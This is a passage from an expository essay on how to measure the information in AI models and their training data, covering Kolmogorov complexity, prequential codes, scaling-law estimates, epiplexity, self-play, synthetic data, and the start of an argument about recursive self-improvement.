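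In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) tested Llama 3 70B on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Noam Chomsky invented in 1957 as a grammatical sentence without meaning. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It then gave "ideas", "sleep" and the first part of "furiously" more than 0.9 each. At these probabilities, four tokens that take up 68 bits in the tokenised text can be encoded in about 2.5 bits. The model learned the sentence from its training data, since no rule of English makes it likely and no engineer wrote it into the code. A model does not memorise most sentences in its corpus in this way, but this one is famous and appears in many documents.

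### The universal interpreter

There is also a direct argument against counting only the code. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and it can be tiny, like Tromp's universal program of 425 bits. Suppose somebody gives an interpreter U a program p as data, together with p's input x. The result is

U(p, x) = p(x).

If p is a billion bits long, the interpreter now does everything a billion-bit program does, although its own code has not grown. The complexity of "the program alone" therefore does not limit what the program can do once it has data.

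This is compatible with Legg's theorem. An interpreter loaded with p is a different predictor from an empty interpreter, and its complexity can be as high as K(p) plus a constant. Applying the limit to a megabyte of training code gives a correct result about the untrained learner, but people use the trained system.

The argument doesn't show that ordinary data is enough. Somebody has to supply p, and p must already be a good predictor. An interpreter given a copy of Wikipedia instead of a program will return a syntax error. A learner has to turn observations into a predictor, which is much harder than running a finished one. How well it can do this depends on both the learner and the observations.

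The same device can also hide complexity. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) describes a string with a program made up of a language model's parameters, the compressed string, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. Since the parameters stay fixed after training, Wan and Mei build them into the universal computer and leave them out of the program's length. The theory permits this because a change of computer alters K only by an additive constant. But for a model the size of Apertus, that constant could be as large as 1.1 trillion bits. Anyone could make any system look simple this way, so a useful comparison has to fix the computer before training starts.

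### Prequential coding

Counting the data doesn't have to mean counting every byte of stored text. A prequential code describes a corpus by using a learner to predict it, and the length of the code depends on how well the learner does. Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws from the Perspective of Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity*, explains the version for language models, following NNCP, a compression program that Fabrice Bellard released in 2019. The sender and the receiver both have the training code and the seed. They then proceed as follows:

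1. Both set up the same untrained network.
2. Both compute the network's probabilities for the next token.
3. The sender encodes the actual token with these probabilities. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
4. The receiver uses the same probabilities to decode the token.
5. Both adjust their networks on that token in exactly the same way, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the receiver has the whole corpus and an exact copy of the trained model, though the sender transmitted no parameters. The message contains only the encoded tokens, the training code, the seed and the number of tokens.

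Step 3 uses arithmetic coding, which can use a fraction of a bit for a token. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's share, divides that share in the same way for the next token, and repeats this until the last token. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave an interval 1/64 wide, and about 6 bits are enough to specify a number inside it.

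For a corpus of D tokens, x₁ to x_D, the length of the encoded tokens is

L_preq = Σ −log₂ p_(i−1)(x_i), summed over i = 1 to D.

Here p_(i−1) is the probability the network assigns after training on the first i − 1 tokens. Each term is the network's loss on a token it has not yet seen, so the code length is the training loss summed over the run, if the run uses each token only once. To bound K(corpus), we must also add the complexity of the training code and the seed.

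Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tested prequential codes on image recognition. The sender and the receiver both had the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and the sender had to transmit the correct labels. To save time, Blier and Ollivier retrained the network after blocks of images instead of after every one. They compared the result with codes that transmit the parameters:

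| Code for the CIFAR-10 labels | Length (thousands of bits) | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| All ten labels equally likely | 166 | 10% |
| Parameters at 32 bits each | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed parameters | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Parameters at variable precision | 89 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Sending an accurate network's parameters, even compressed, took at least 80 times as many bits as listing the labels. The prequential code took about a quarter as many bits as the list and gave an equally accurate network. For handwritten digits, it took 2 per cent as many. The data and the model together can therefore have a short description even when the model has many parameters.

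Prequential codes use extra bits early on, because a large network predicts badly when it has seen little data. The best network in these tests predicted new labels better than guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't fall below that of guessing until 5,000.

Elmoznino and colleagues show that the same formula describes learning from a prompt. A language model with frozen parameters predicts each item in the prompt from the earlier ones, so the sum of its losses is a prequential code for the prompt. Here the learner is the language model itself, so a full description also has to include the model's complexity, K(T), which for Apertus could be up to 141 gigabytes. Without this term, a learner that contained a copy of the prompt would seem to describe it in zero bits.

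### The information a model absorbs

A prequential code covers the corpus and the model jointly. To estimate how much of it describes the model, Blier and Ollivier subtract the bits that the corpus would have taken if the receiver had had the finished model from the start:

absorbed information ≈ cumulative loss − final loss per token × D.

On a graph of loss against tokens, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity paper both use this area as the description length of the final model.

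The biased coin from the discussion of two-part codes shows that the estimate can be sensible. A predictor that starts with no information about the bias can set the probability of heads to (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. If a million tosses include 900,000 heads, encoding them with these predictions takes about 10 bits more than encoding them with the known bias. Stating the bias in the two-part code took about as many bits.

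The result depends on which examples we use to measure the final loss. Suppose the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are random, and a network trains on them repeatedly until it has memorised them all. Its cumulative loss on the first pass is about 166,000 bits. Its final loss on the same labels is almost zero, so it has absorbed about 166,000 bits, which is correct because its parameters now contain the list of labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures the final loss on new examples instead. The network does no better than guessing on those, so the result is about zero. This version leaves out memorised noise, which is an advantage over measuring how many bits the parameters hold. The two versions should give similar results for a language model that sees each token once.

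Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish training that teaches a model a new ability from training that brings out an ability it already has. A few examples may be enough to bring out a broad ability, and the model then absorbs little information. The amount absorbed in the last stage of training can therefore greatly understate how much data the ability required in total.

The subtraction is only a heuristic. Finzi and colleagues, in their paper on compute-optimal models, derive it from the identity

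K(h) = K(X, h) − K(X | h), up to a small term,

where X is the corpus, h is the model, and K(X, h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. The cumulative loss bounds K(X, h) from above, and the final loss bounds K(X | h) from above. Subtracting one upper bound from another gives a number that can be too high or too low. Qiu and colleagues also point out that nobody can rebuild the model from the bits that remain.

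The estimate includes only information that improves predictions, so it can badly understate how much a learner has absorbed. In an artificial example, a learner copies every token into spare parameters but always guesses at random. Its loss never falls, so by this estimate it has absorbed nothing, although its parameters contain the entire corpus.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that under one condition the estimate, which is the cumulative loss minus the final loss, is on average at least the length of a description of the trained parameters, in a code designed for the parameters that this training procedure tends to produce. The condition is that the final model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could by inferring them from the parameters. The copying learner fails this condition because anyone can read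 the labels out of its parameters. Models that fit their training data poorly can also fail it, and these may include language models, whose final loss is still almost 3 bits per token. Yang and colleagues leave large-scale pretraining to future work. However, across 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance.

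### An estimate for 15 trillion tokens

To apply the formula to a large language model, we need its loss at every stage of training. A scaling law, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, can serve as a substitute. The best-known law has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this law in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the law again:

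L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, in nats per token.

The absorbed information follows in four steps:

1. Treat the loss after u tokens as L(N, u) and add it up from 0 to D. The cumulative loss is D(E + A/N^α) + B·D^(1−β)/(1−β).
2. Multiply the final loss by D, which gives D(E + A/N^α) + B·D^(1−β).
3. Subtract. The terms with E and A cancel, leaving β/(1−β) × B·D^(1−β).
4. Insert the constants and D = 15 trillion. The result is 2.7 × 10^11 nats, or 3.9 × 10^11 bits, which is 49 gigabytes.

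Finzi and colleagues omit the factor B from the expression in step 3. This doesn't change their conclusion about how fast the information grows, but it would reduce the figure here to 24 megabytes.

The absorbed information takes up 49 gigabytes, about a third of the size of Apertus's parameter file. The tokenised corpus is about 650 times the size of the absorbed information, and the raw text about 1,200 times. The information grows more slowly than the corpus, since doubling the number of tokens raises it by only 55 per cent. By the end of the run, the model absorbs about one bit for every 60 additional tokens.

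The figure is reliable to an order of magnitude at best. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest run used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of 15 trillion. Their unrounded constants also give 78 gigabytes instead of 49. The form of the law is doubtful too. Because N cancels, the law implies that a network with a million parameters would absorb the same 49 gigabytes, which it has no room to store. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other. On one collection of training runs, this law had less than half the error of the older form when extrapolated to larger datasets.

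Loss curves from real runs can give higher figures than the law does, partly because the law describes finished runs. A model halfway through a long run usually has a higher loss than one that finished at that point. For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that the absorbed information exceeded the size of the parameters at 4 bits each. They expected this to reverse at some model size above 20 to 30 billion parameters.

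Other evidence suggests that the method overestimates how much a model contains. The 49 gigabytes come to 5.6 bits per parameter, more than the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues' networks could hold. Qiu and colleagues point out that a prequential code includes, at every step, bits for everything the model has yet to learn, although the model can learn only a little of this at once. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the scaling law gives 5.9 bits per parameter, whereas their requential code used roughly 1 bit per parameter for models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The comparison is indirect, because that code describes a student model, but it suggests that 49 gigabytes is nearer the top of the plausible range than the bottom.

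### Noise in the corpus

The most obvious objection to counting a corpus at its full size is that a model discards most of it. The scaling law makes it possible to split up the prequential code for 15 trillion tokens and a model the size of Apertus:

| Part of the code | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data | 4.92 TB | 93.3% |
| Extra loss from the limited number of parameters | 220 GB | 4.2% |
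| Extra loss from limited data, at its final level | 85 GB | 1.6% |
| Absorbed information | 49 GB | 0.9% |
| Total | 5.27 TB | 100% |

The code is about a sixth as long as the tokenised corpus, but 37 times as long as the parameter file. More than 90% of it encodes details that are unpredictable under the law. For example, when a web page gives a random ten-digit phone number, the sender needs about 33 bits to encode it, and the model will probably never use them. Qiu and colleagues note that the part of a prequential code that encodes unpredictable details keeps growing at a steady rate even after a model has stopped learning.

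Some of the 4.92 terabytes may not be noise. For example, encrypted text looks random to a language model, but a short program with the key could produce it. Even so, the size of a corpus is a very loose upper bound on what a model has learned from it. The argument that outside information must come from data still holds, but it supports counting only the information the model absorbed, not the full size of the corpus.

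### Priors and experience

François Chollet, who introduced the ARC puzzles, proposed a definition of intelligence in 2019 that charges a system for both its code and its data, but only for the relevant information in them. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Let S be the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill on a task. The definition uses three quantities, each as a share of K(S):

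- Priors, P, are the part of S that the system already contains at the start: [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] / K(S).
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information in the training data. Each step adds [K(S | system) − K(S | system, new data)] / K(S).
- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the part of S that is still missing for somebody who has the initial system and the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples.

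A system's intelligence is then, roughly, the average of

skill × G / (P + E)

over a range of tasks, with more weight for more valuable tasks.

Suppose S takes 1,000 bits. One system starts with 600 of them and gets 200 from its training data, so P + E is 0.8. Another starts with 100 and gets 300, so P + E is 0.4. If skill and difficulty are the same for both, the second system scores twice as high. Adding a terabyte of irrelevant text to the training data would not change either total.

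This definition makes it less important where the code ends and the data begins. The relevant part of what a language model learns from its corpus counts as experience if we start from an untrained network, and as priors if we start from the pretrained model. Pasting a parameter file into the source code therefore doesn't make a system look more intelligent. The total of priors and experience can still differ between the two starting points, because E counts the same fact again each time a slow learner needs to see it.

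No program can compute K, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly. The ARC puzzles apply the idea indirectly. Their designers try to rely only on basic notions of objects, goals, counting and geometry, and to use test puzzles that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Developers can still help their model in other ways, for example by adapting the test set-up to it. Any information about the puzzles in such a set-up would count as part of the priors, but a higher score could also come from a format that lets the model use what it already knows.

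Chollet's measure can't replace K in Legg's theorem, because it concerns how efficiently a system learned, not how much it can predict. A system that needed an entire library to learn its skills could score badly and still predict far more than an efficient learner with little data.

### Counting the same data twice

Data can be part of the program that makes predictions or part of what the program has to predict. An argument that treats the same data as both counts it twice. Suppose somebody calls Apertus a 32-terabyte system because of its training text, then cites its success in predicting that text as evidence of what a system of that size can do. A program that stored the text and read it out would do better, because it would make no errors.

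Wan considers this case in terms of complexity. The complexity of the data x and the model y together is about K(y) + K(x | y), the complexity of the model plus that of the data given the model. Making y a copy of x reduces K(x | y) to almost nothing but raises K(y) to K(x), so copying saves no bits. For the same reason, it is a mistake to add the complexity of the parameter file to that of the code and corpus, because the code and corpus already determine the parameters, apart from the seed and hardware noise.

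Prequential coding avoids double counting because the network predicts each token before training on it. Order also matters when applying Legg's theorem, since a corpus can raise the limit on what a predictor can learn only for sequences that come after that corpus. If a test question also appears in the training text, the same data is used for both training and testing, and a correct answer may be just a stored copy.

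### Data consulted at run time

Many systems can search the web, read files or take measurements while they work. If everything a system could consult counts towards its complexity, a ten-line script that opens web pages is as complex as the whole web, and there is no upper limit on the complexity of a doorbell with a camera. Such a measure doesn't distinguish capable systems from trivial ones.

An agent that observes its surroundings has only a finite amount of data at any given time, so complexity can still constrain it, although some people conclude otherwise because there is no limit in the very long run. A gigabit-per-second connection delivers at most about 4 petabytes in a year. A language model can also use only what fits into its prompt, and 100,000 tokens at 17 bits each take up about 0.2 megabytes.

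A more useful rule is to count what the system has stored when it makes its prediction. With its training text on an attached disk and suitable search software, Apertus could look up a phone number from any page in the corpus, but on its own it could recall very few. The two systems have the same training history but are different predictors. The complexity of the first is at most about 32 terabytes, and that of the second is at most about 141 gigabytes.

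For data that everyone can consult, conditional complexity works better. Suppose a predictor p can look things up in a public text y. A program that contradicts p can look things up in y too, so Legg's construction produces a sequence ω with

K(ω | y) ≤ K(p | y) + c.

Relative to the public text, the predictor's ceiling is at most the complexity of whatever the predictor contains that the text does not supply. But if a trading firm's program relies on unpublished records, a rival needs those records, or enough information to reconstruct the program's predictions without them, to produce prices that the program always gets wrong.

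## Learning without outside data: self-play and computation

Systems that learn by playing against themselves are a problem for all three ways of counting, because they learn a great deal from almost no outside information. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules and its own games. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes the training loop, in which a neural network assigns a probability to each legal move, the system uses these probabilities to play out games, and training raises the probabilities of the moves with the best average results. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. Critics objected that Stockfish played without its opening library and with too little memory. The results in Go were more striking. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier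 version, was rated over 1,500 points above the best human players, on a scale where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75 per cent.

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the network has tens of millions of parameters, and Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in them comes from. At 32 bits each, 75 million parameters take up 300 megabytes, which is one rough estimate of the size of the file. Hardware noise aside, the derivation used for Apertus gives

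K(parameters) ≤ K(code) + K(rules) + K(seed) + K(number of games) + c.

After a billion games the network beats everybody, while after one game it plays almost at random. Yet the upper bound on its complexity is only a few dozen bits higher after a billion games, because writing down the number one billion takes about 30 bits. Both versions of the network also have a 300-megabyte parameter file, and their only outside data is the same few hundred bytes of rules.

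Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish them because it ignores running time. By this measure, the instruction "play a billion games and keep the result" is equivalent to the result, although only the finished network is ready to play. Minimax is a more extreme case. It examines every possible continuation to the end of the game, assuming both sides always choose their best move. A short program can implement it and would play perfect chess, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board.

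### Complexity with a deadline

A simple repair is to limit how long programs can run. Time-bounded complexity, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Suppose t steps are enough to copy a large file or to play and learn from one game, but far too few for the whole training run. The network after one game still has a short description, because its training program finishes within t steps. For the network after a billion games, the training program takes too long, and the shortest known description that meets the limit may be a compressed copy of the network file. Nobody can rule out a short program that prints this network within t steps, but K^t at least allows the two networks' complexities to differ by hundreds of megabytes.

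Levin's version sets no time limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. It gives the networks nearly the same complexity, because each doubling of the running time adds only one bit. A training run of 10^23 steps would add 76 bits.

K^t is still a poor measure of what a learner can get out of data. A million coin tosses have a very high K^t but contain nothing to learn. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has a low K^t, because a short, fast program can print it from the seed, but a learner without the seed can't tell it apart from coin tosses.

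An older concept, sophistication, tries to separate structure from noise. It splits a near-shortest description of a string into a program that halts on every input and the data given to that program, and it measures only the program. Finzi and colleagues show that sophistication no longer separates the two if a time limit is just added to its definition. An interpreter that stops at a time limit always halts and can be very short, so it can serve as the program for any string, with everything specific to the string moved into the data. The program is then equally small for a Shakespeare play and for random noise.

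### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues' own measure, which they published in January 2026, is epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It begins with a two-part code and a time limit T. The model has to be a program P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and also generate samples. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

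Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. X is the dataset, which the definition treats as a random draw from some source, and E is the average over such draws. The two parts of the minimum are

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity, and

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy.

Epiplexity is the size of the best model for an observer with a given amount of computing time, and time-bounded entropy measures what that model still can't predict. The interpreter trick, in which the model is only an interpreter and the second part of the description holds the actual program, no longer works because the second part must encode the data with the model's probabilities.

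| Source of n bits | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | a small constant | about n |
| Either 0101… or 1010…, with equal chances | a small constant | a small constant |
| Pseudorandom generator with a secret seed | almost constant | almost n |

The last row assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

Finzi and colleagues use the two quantities to resolve three apparent paradoxes:

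- Deterministic processing can't add information to data, beyond the small amount in the processing program. Yet self-play and synthetic data improve models.
- The total information in two objects is the same whichever comes first, since K(x) + K(y|x) and K(y) + K(x|y) differ only slightly. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than backwards.
- A model that maximises the probability of its training data can at best match the process that produced the data. Yet models seem to learn things that this process never used.

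The theoretical statements all hold for an observer with unlimited time, but they have exceptions when time is limited, some of them proven. For example, a pseudorandom generator that stretches k random bits into n bits raises the time-bounded entropy by almost n − k, so computation can create apparent randomness.

The theorem about structure is much weaker. It guarantees that some n-bit sources have epiplexity of at least order log n, which is a few dozen bits when n is a billion. The source in the proof also contains a secret key far longer than that, so the theorem doesn't show that a short program can create structure. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general rule limiting epiplexity to the length of the generating program plus a constant, but they haven't proved this, so the claim that matters for AlphaZero rests on experiments.

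### How to estimate it

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments search through neural networks:

1. Train networks of many sizes on data from the source.
2. At each stage of training, estimate the description length of the model. This can be the area between the loss curve and the final loss, or the length of a requential code, in which a student network learns from text that a teacher selects.
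3. Add the bits needed to encode a dataset of M tokens with that model.
4. Calculate the computing time, which is about 6ND + 2NM operations for N parameters and D training tokens.
5. For each time budget, take the model with the smallest total. Its two parts are the estimates of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy.

The area under the loss curve is usually several times larger than the requential figure, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long. Both methods measure what one kind of network learned with one kind of training, and a different program might need fewer bits.

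### Structure from simple rules

The experiments closest to self-play use elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells can take eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify an update rule. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

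| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the pattern shifts along the row | low | low |
| 30 | looks random | as high as possible | almost none |
| 54 | moving shapes that collide | medium | high |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the pattern has moved 48 places. Networks learned this quickly and then had nothing more to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, while on rule 54 their loss kept falling as they trained. All three programs are the same length and take the same time to run, so a program's length and the computing power it uses don't determine how much a learner can gain from its output.

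A variation of the experiment shows that epiplexity can also fall as computing power grows. The networks had to predict rule 54 over 64 steps, either directly or by writing out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity rose with computing power as the networks learned more shapes and collisions. Above a certain level of computing power, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule itself and now had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly.

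They explain AlphaZero in the same way. Playing chess well with a moderate amount of computing requires a network that contains a lot of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, whereas minimax could play without that knowledge if it had an astronomical amount of computing. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure AlphaZero, and their own chess models learned from human games.

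### The order of the data

Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, so a text that states the primes first is much easier to predict than one that states the product first. Finzi and colleagues prove that such differences exist for an observer with limited computing power if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also trained a transformer on eight steps of the cellular automaton rule 30. It predicted the steps forwards as well as is theoretically possible, but fell short of that limit when predicting them backwards.

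A more natural test used chess games from Lichess and models of 1 million to 160 million parameters. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except at small budgets, where the formats hardly differed. After further training on 50,000 examples, models from both formats solved difficult puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

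Both versions contain the same games and have practically the same Kolmogorov complexity. A measure of the training data's usable structure therefore has to specify the order of the data and the learner's computing power, as well as the files. A laboratory with ten times the budget can usually extract more from the same corpus.

How much a learner can gain from data also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to simulated market crises, which can teach a risk model something because the model sees the simulated prices but not the simulator's code. If the model also has the code and enough time to run it, the epiplexity of the simulated prices can fall sharply. A chess player with a minute per move, by contrast, gains nothing from a copy of AlphaZero's training program because a minute is too short to run it.

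### Learning more than the generator contains

The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then scatter the clues. A reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to work it out from the clues, which the author never had to do. Finzi and colleagues take this example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and test the idea in two settings.

In one experiment, a program runs rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, and the network sees the starting row with up to five cells hidden. Its loss always fell to one bit per hidden cell, the lowest value possible. The computing power needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the network tries every combination of hidden values and discards those that don't fit the output so far. Epiplexity also grew, although the program generating the data had hardly changed.

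In the other, a generator writes a sequence of 512 symbols using a random table of the chances that each of eight symbols follows another. The network is given all, part or none of the table. With the whole table, it only has to look up the probabilities, and with none of it, it only has to estimate them from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when the network was given part of the table and had to learn both skills. The generator never estimates probabilities, so the program that made the data did not contain that skill.

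### Text, images and later tests

Epiplexity also differs between kinds of natural data: in a comparison of five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, text had the most and images the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues later also ranked text above images using their improved requential code, which assigned very little structure to random strings or simple repetition.

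For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combined published scaling laws with the area under the loss curve. For a trillion tokens and unlimited computing power, their formula and constants give these values:

| Data | Epiplexity | Share of total information |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 GB | 3.3% |
| Images, divided into coded patches | 1.7 GB | 0.3% |
| Video, divided into coded patches | 0.9 GB | 0.4% |
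| Images, pixel by pixel | 0.6 GB | 0.15% |

The absolute sizes are probably several times too high, given how the area compares with requential coding. The two image rows also differ by a factor of almost three, so the size depends on how engineers encode a picture as well as on its content.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that structure learned from one source can help with unfamiliar tasks, although they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee this. Part of their evidence comes from ADO, a method that shifts the mix of training text towards sources on which the loss is falling fastest. On the Pile, a large public collection of text, ADO gave higher epiplexity and better results on seven tasks than ordinary sampling.

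That evidence now looks weaker. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) calls the link between epiplexity and performance on unfamiliar tasks largely untested. They found that training on the largest part of the Pile alone gave better results than selecting data with ADO, so good results on the Pile are weak evidence that a selection method works. They did find a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and test scores, but across only five sources of text.

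They then built a selector that directly targets higher epiplexity and tested it on a more balanced collection. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on ten tasks was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for ADO and 42.2 without selection. For models with 124 million parameters, the selector matched ADO. The gains are in the predicted direction, but both the gains and the models are small.

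The estimates may also overstate how much information a network still contains. Qiu and colleagues note that the length of a requential code can only grow during training, even when the network forgets what it learned earlier.

### Synthetic data and checked answers

Suppose a laboratory has a trained model, lets it write a large amount of text, and trains a new model on the result. If the sampling uses pseudorandom numbers, then

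K(new model) ≤ K(old model) + K(pipeline code) + K(seed) + c.

The synthetic text doesn't appear in the bound, even if it fills terabytes, because the bound's other terms determine what the text is. Adding its size to that of the training data would overstate the amount of outside information.

Reinforcement learning from checked answers adds two terms, one for the list of problems and one for the checker. When the checker is a program, such as the rules of a game or a set of software tests, its verdicts contain no information beyond what is in the program and the answers it receives. Human judgements and laboratory measurements can add new facts, but only slowly. A yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit, so a million of them add at most 125 kilobytes. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers adds at most 10 bits. Most of what a model gains from such training must therefore come from the original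 corpus and from computation.

Computation makes answers easier to reach. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, and a checker picks out the successes. After training on these, the model may succeed at the first attempt. The new model need not contain any more outside information, because anyone with the old model and the checker could have found the same answers by making enough attempts. But a user who can make only one attempt would be about a thousand times as likely to succeed with the new model.

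Generated data can also be worthless, for the same reasons as the output of rules 15 and 30. Su and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 to write text and another to learn from it, and compared three ways of rewarding the writer:

- A reward for text that the learner found easy to predict led to endless repetition. Nearly half of all four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 3 per cent in real text.
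- A reward for how much the learner improved on the latest batch led to near-gibberish.
- A reward for how much the learner improved on everything written so far, which approximates the gain in epiplexity, kept the text fairly natural.

After further training on seven language tasks, the learner with the epiplexity reward averaged 76.7 points, up from 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But a learner trained on text from a writer with no extra training averaged 76.0, and Su and colleagues consider the differences between the writers small compared with the variation between runs. Training on the same amount of real web text worked about as well, so some of the improvement may come simply from more training. Every learner also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

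When both copies started from random parameters instead, the synthetic text made practically no difference. The computation could use what GPT-2's original corpus had supplied, but could not replace it. AlphaZero did start from random parameters, but the rules of a game determine exactly who has won, and no comparable rule exists for good English.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports more encouraging results with data from short programs. It estimated the epiplexity of each program's output with a tiny network, then pretrained models on that output and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. Models pretrained on output with higher epiplexity tended to predict the text better (a rank correlation of −0.64 with the error measure), while the unpredictability of the output had no clear effect. Epiplexity seems able to identify a promising kind of data, but not yet to choose reliably between close candidates.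 In two of three searches for better programs, an earlier candidate had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final one led to better predictions.

### A proof that is simple and hard to find

The difference between outside information and computation is especially clear in mathematics. Given a provable statement and a program that checks formal proofs, a brute-force search like the one for a superintelligence will find a proof by running the checker on all possible texts, shortest first, until one proves the statement. The complexity of this proof is at most K(statement) + K(checker) + c, even if the proof is a million pages long. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about epiplexity, applies the same reasoning to the collection of theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program describes the collection for an observer with unlimited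 time, but an observer with limited time does better with a longer program that stores useful lemmas and methods. The collection's epiplexity is therefore probably much higher than its complexity.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. Measured by K, the first proof on the list adds almost nothing to the statement and the checker. The agents' proof is probably a different one and may be somewhat more complex, because it contains arbitrary choices such as names and detours. This complexity doesn't explain why the proof was hard to find.

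Going through the list was infeasible, because finding even a 100-character proof could mean checking about 10^240 texts. The agents could search far more selectively because their underlying models had learned from a large body of human writing. That writing was unnecessary in principle, but in practice it replaced an impossible amount of computation. Counting the bits that a proof logically requires leaves out this contribution.

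### Legg's argument with a clock

People who count only the code can rightly reply that Legg's argument also works when programs have limited time. Suppose engineers freeze a network after a long period of self-play and use it as a predictor. A short program can repeat the training run, store the resulting network, and then output the opposite of every prediction the network makes. The training run happens only once, so the average time it adds per bit shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. The sequence is therefore simple and, in the long run, fast to compute, yet the trained network gets every bit wrong.

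This reply succeeds for guarantees about infinite sequences. If the limit applies only to average time in the long run, no amount of self-play can raise the guarantee much above the complexity of the original code, rules and seed, even though self-play creates structure by computation.

The reply is much weaker over any period that matters to a user. If training took 10^23 operations and a prediction takes 10^9, repeating the training takes as much computation as 10^14 predictions, which would take about three million years to make at one per second. If the contradicting program has to produce every bit on time from the start, it can't retrain the network and has to contain it or an equally fast substitute. The ceiling on the guarantee can then be as high as the network's time-bounded complexity, which may be hundreds of megabytes.

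How far the limit reaches therefore depends on whether the computation used in training is counted. If it is, the trained network has no advantage over a rival with the same short code and the same total amount of computation. If counting starts only after training, the network keeps the benefit of its training computation until a rival does a similar training run or obtains a copy of the network.

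## Whether a program can improve beyond its own complexity

If a program's output can't be much more complex than the program, it may seem that no program can build a better one. That would rule out recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, the successor designs a better one still, and so on. The argument goes as follows:

1. A program p can output a program q only if K(q) ≤ K(p) + c, where c is a constant.
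2. A program that predicts the world better must have a higher complexity.
3. Therefore p can't output a program that predicts the world better than p does.

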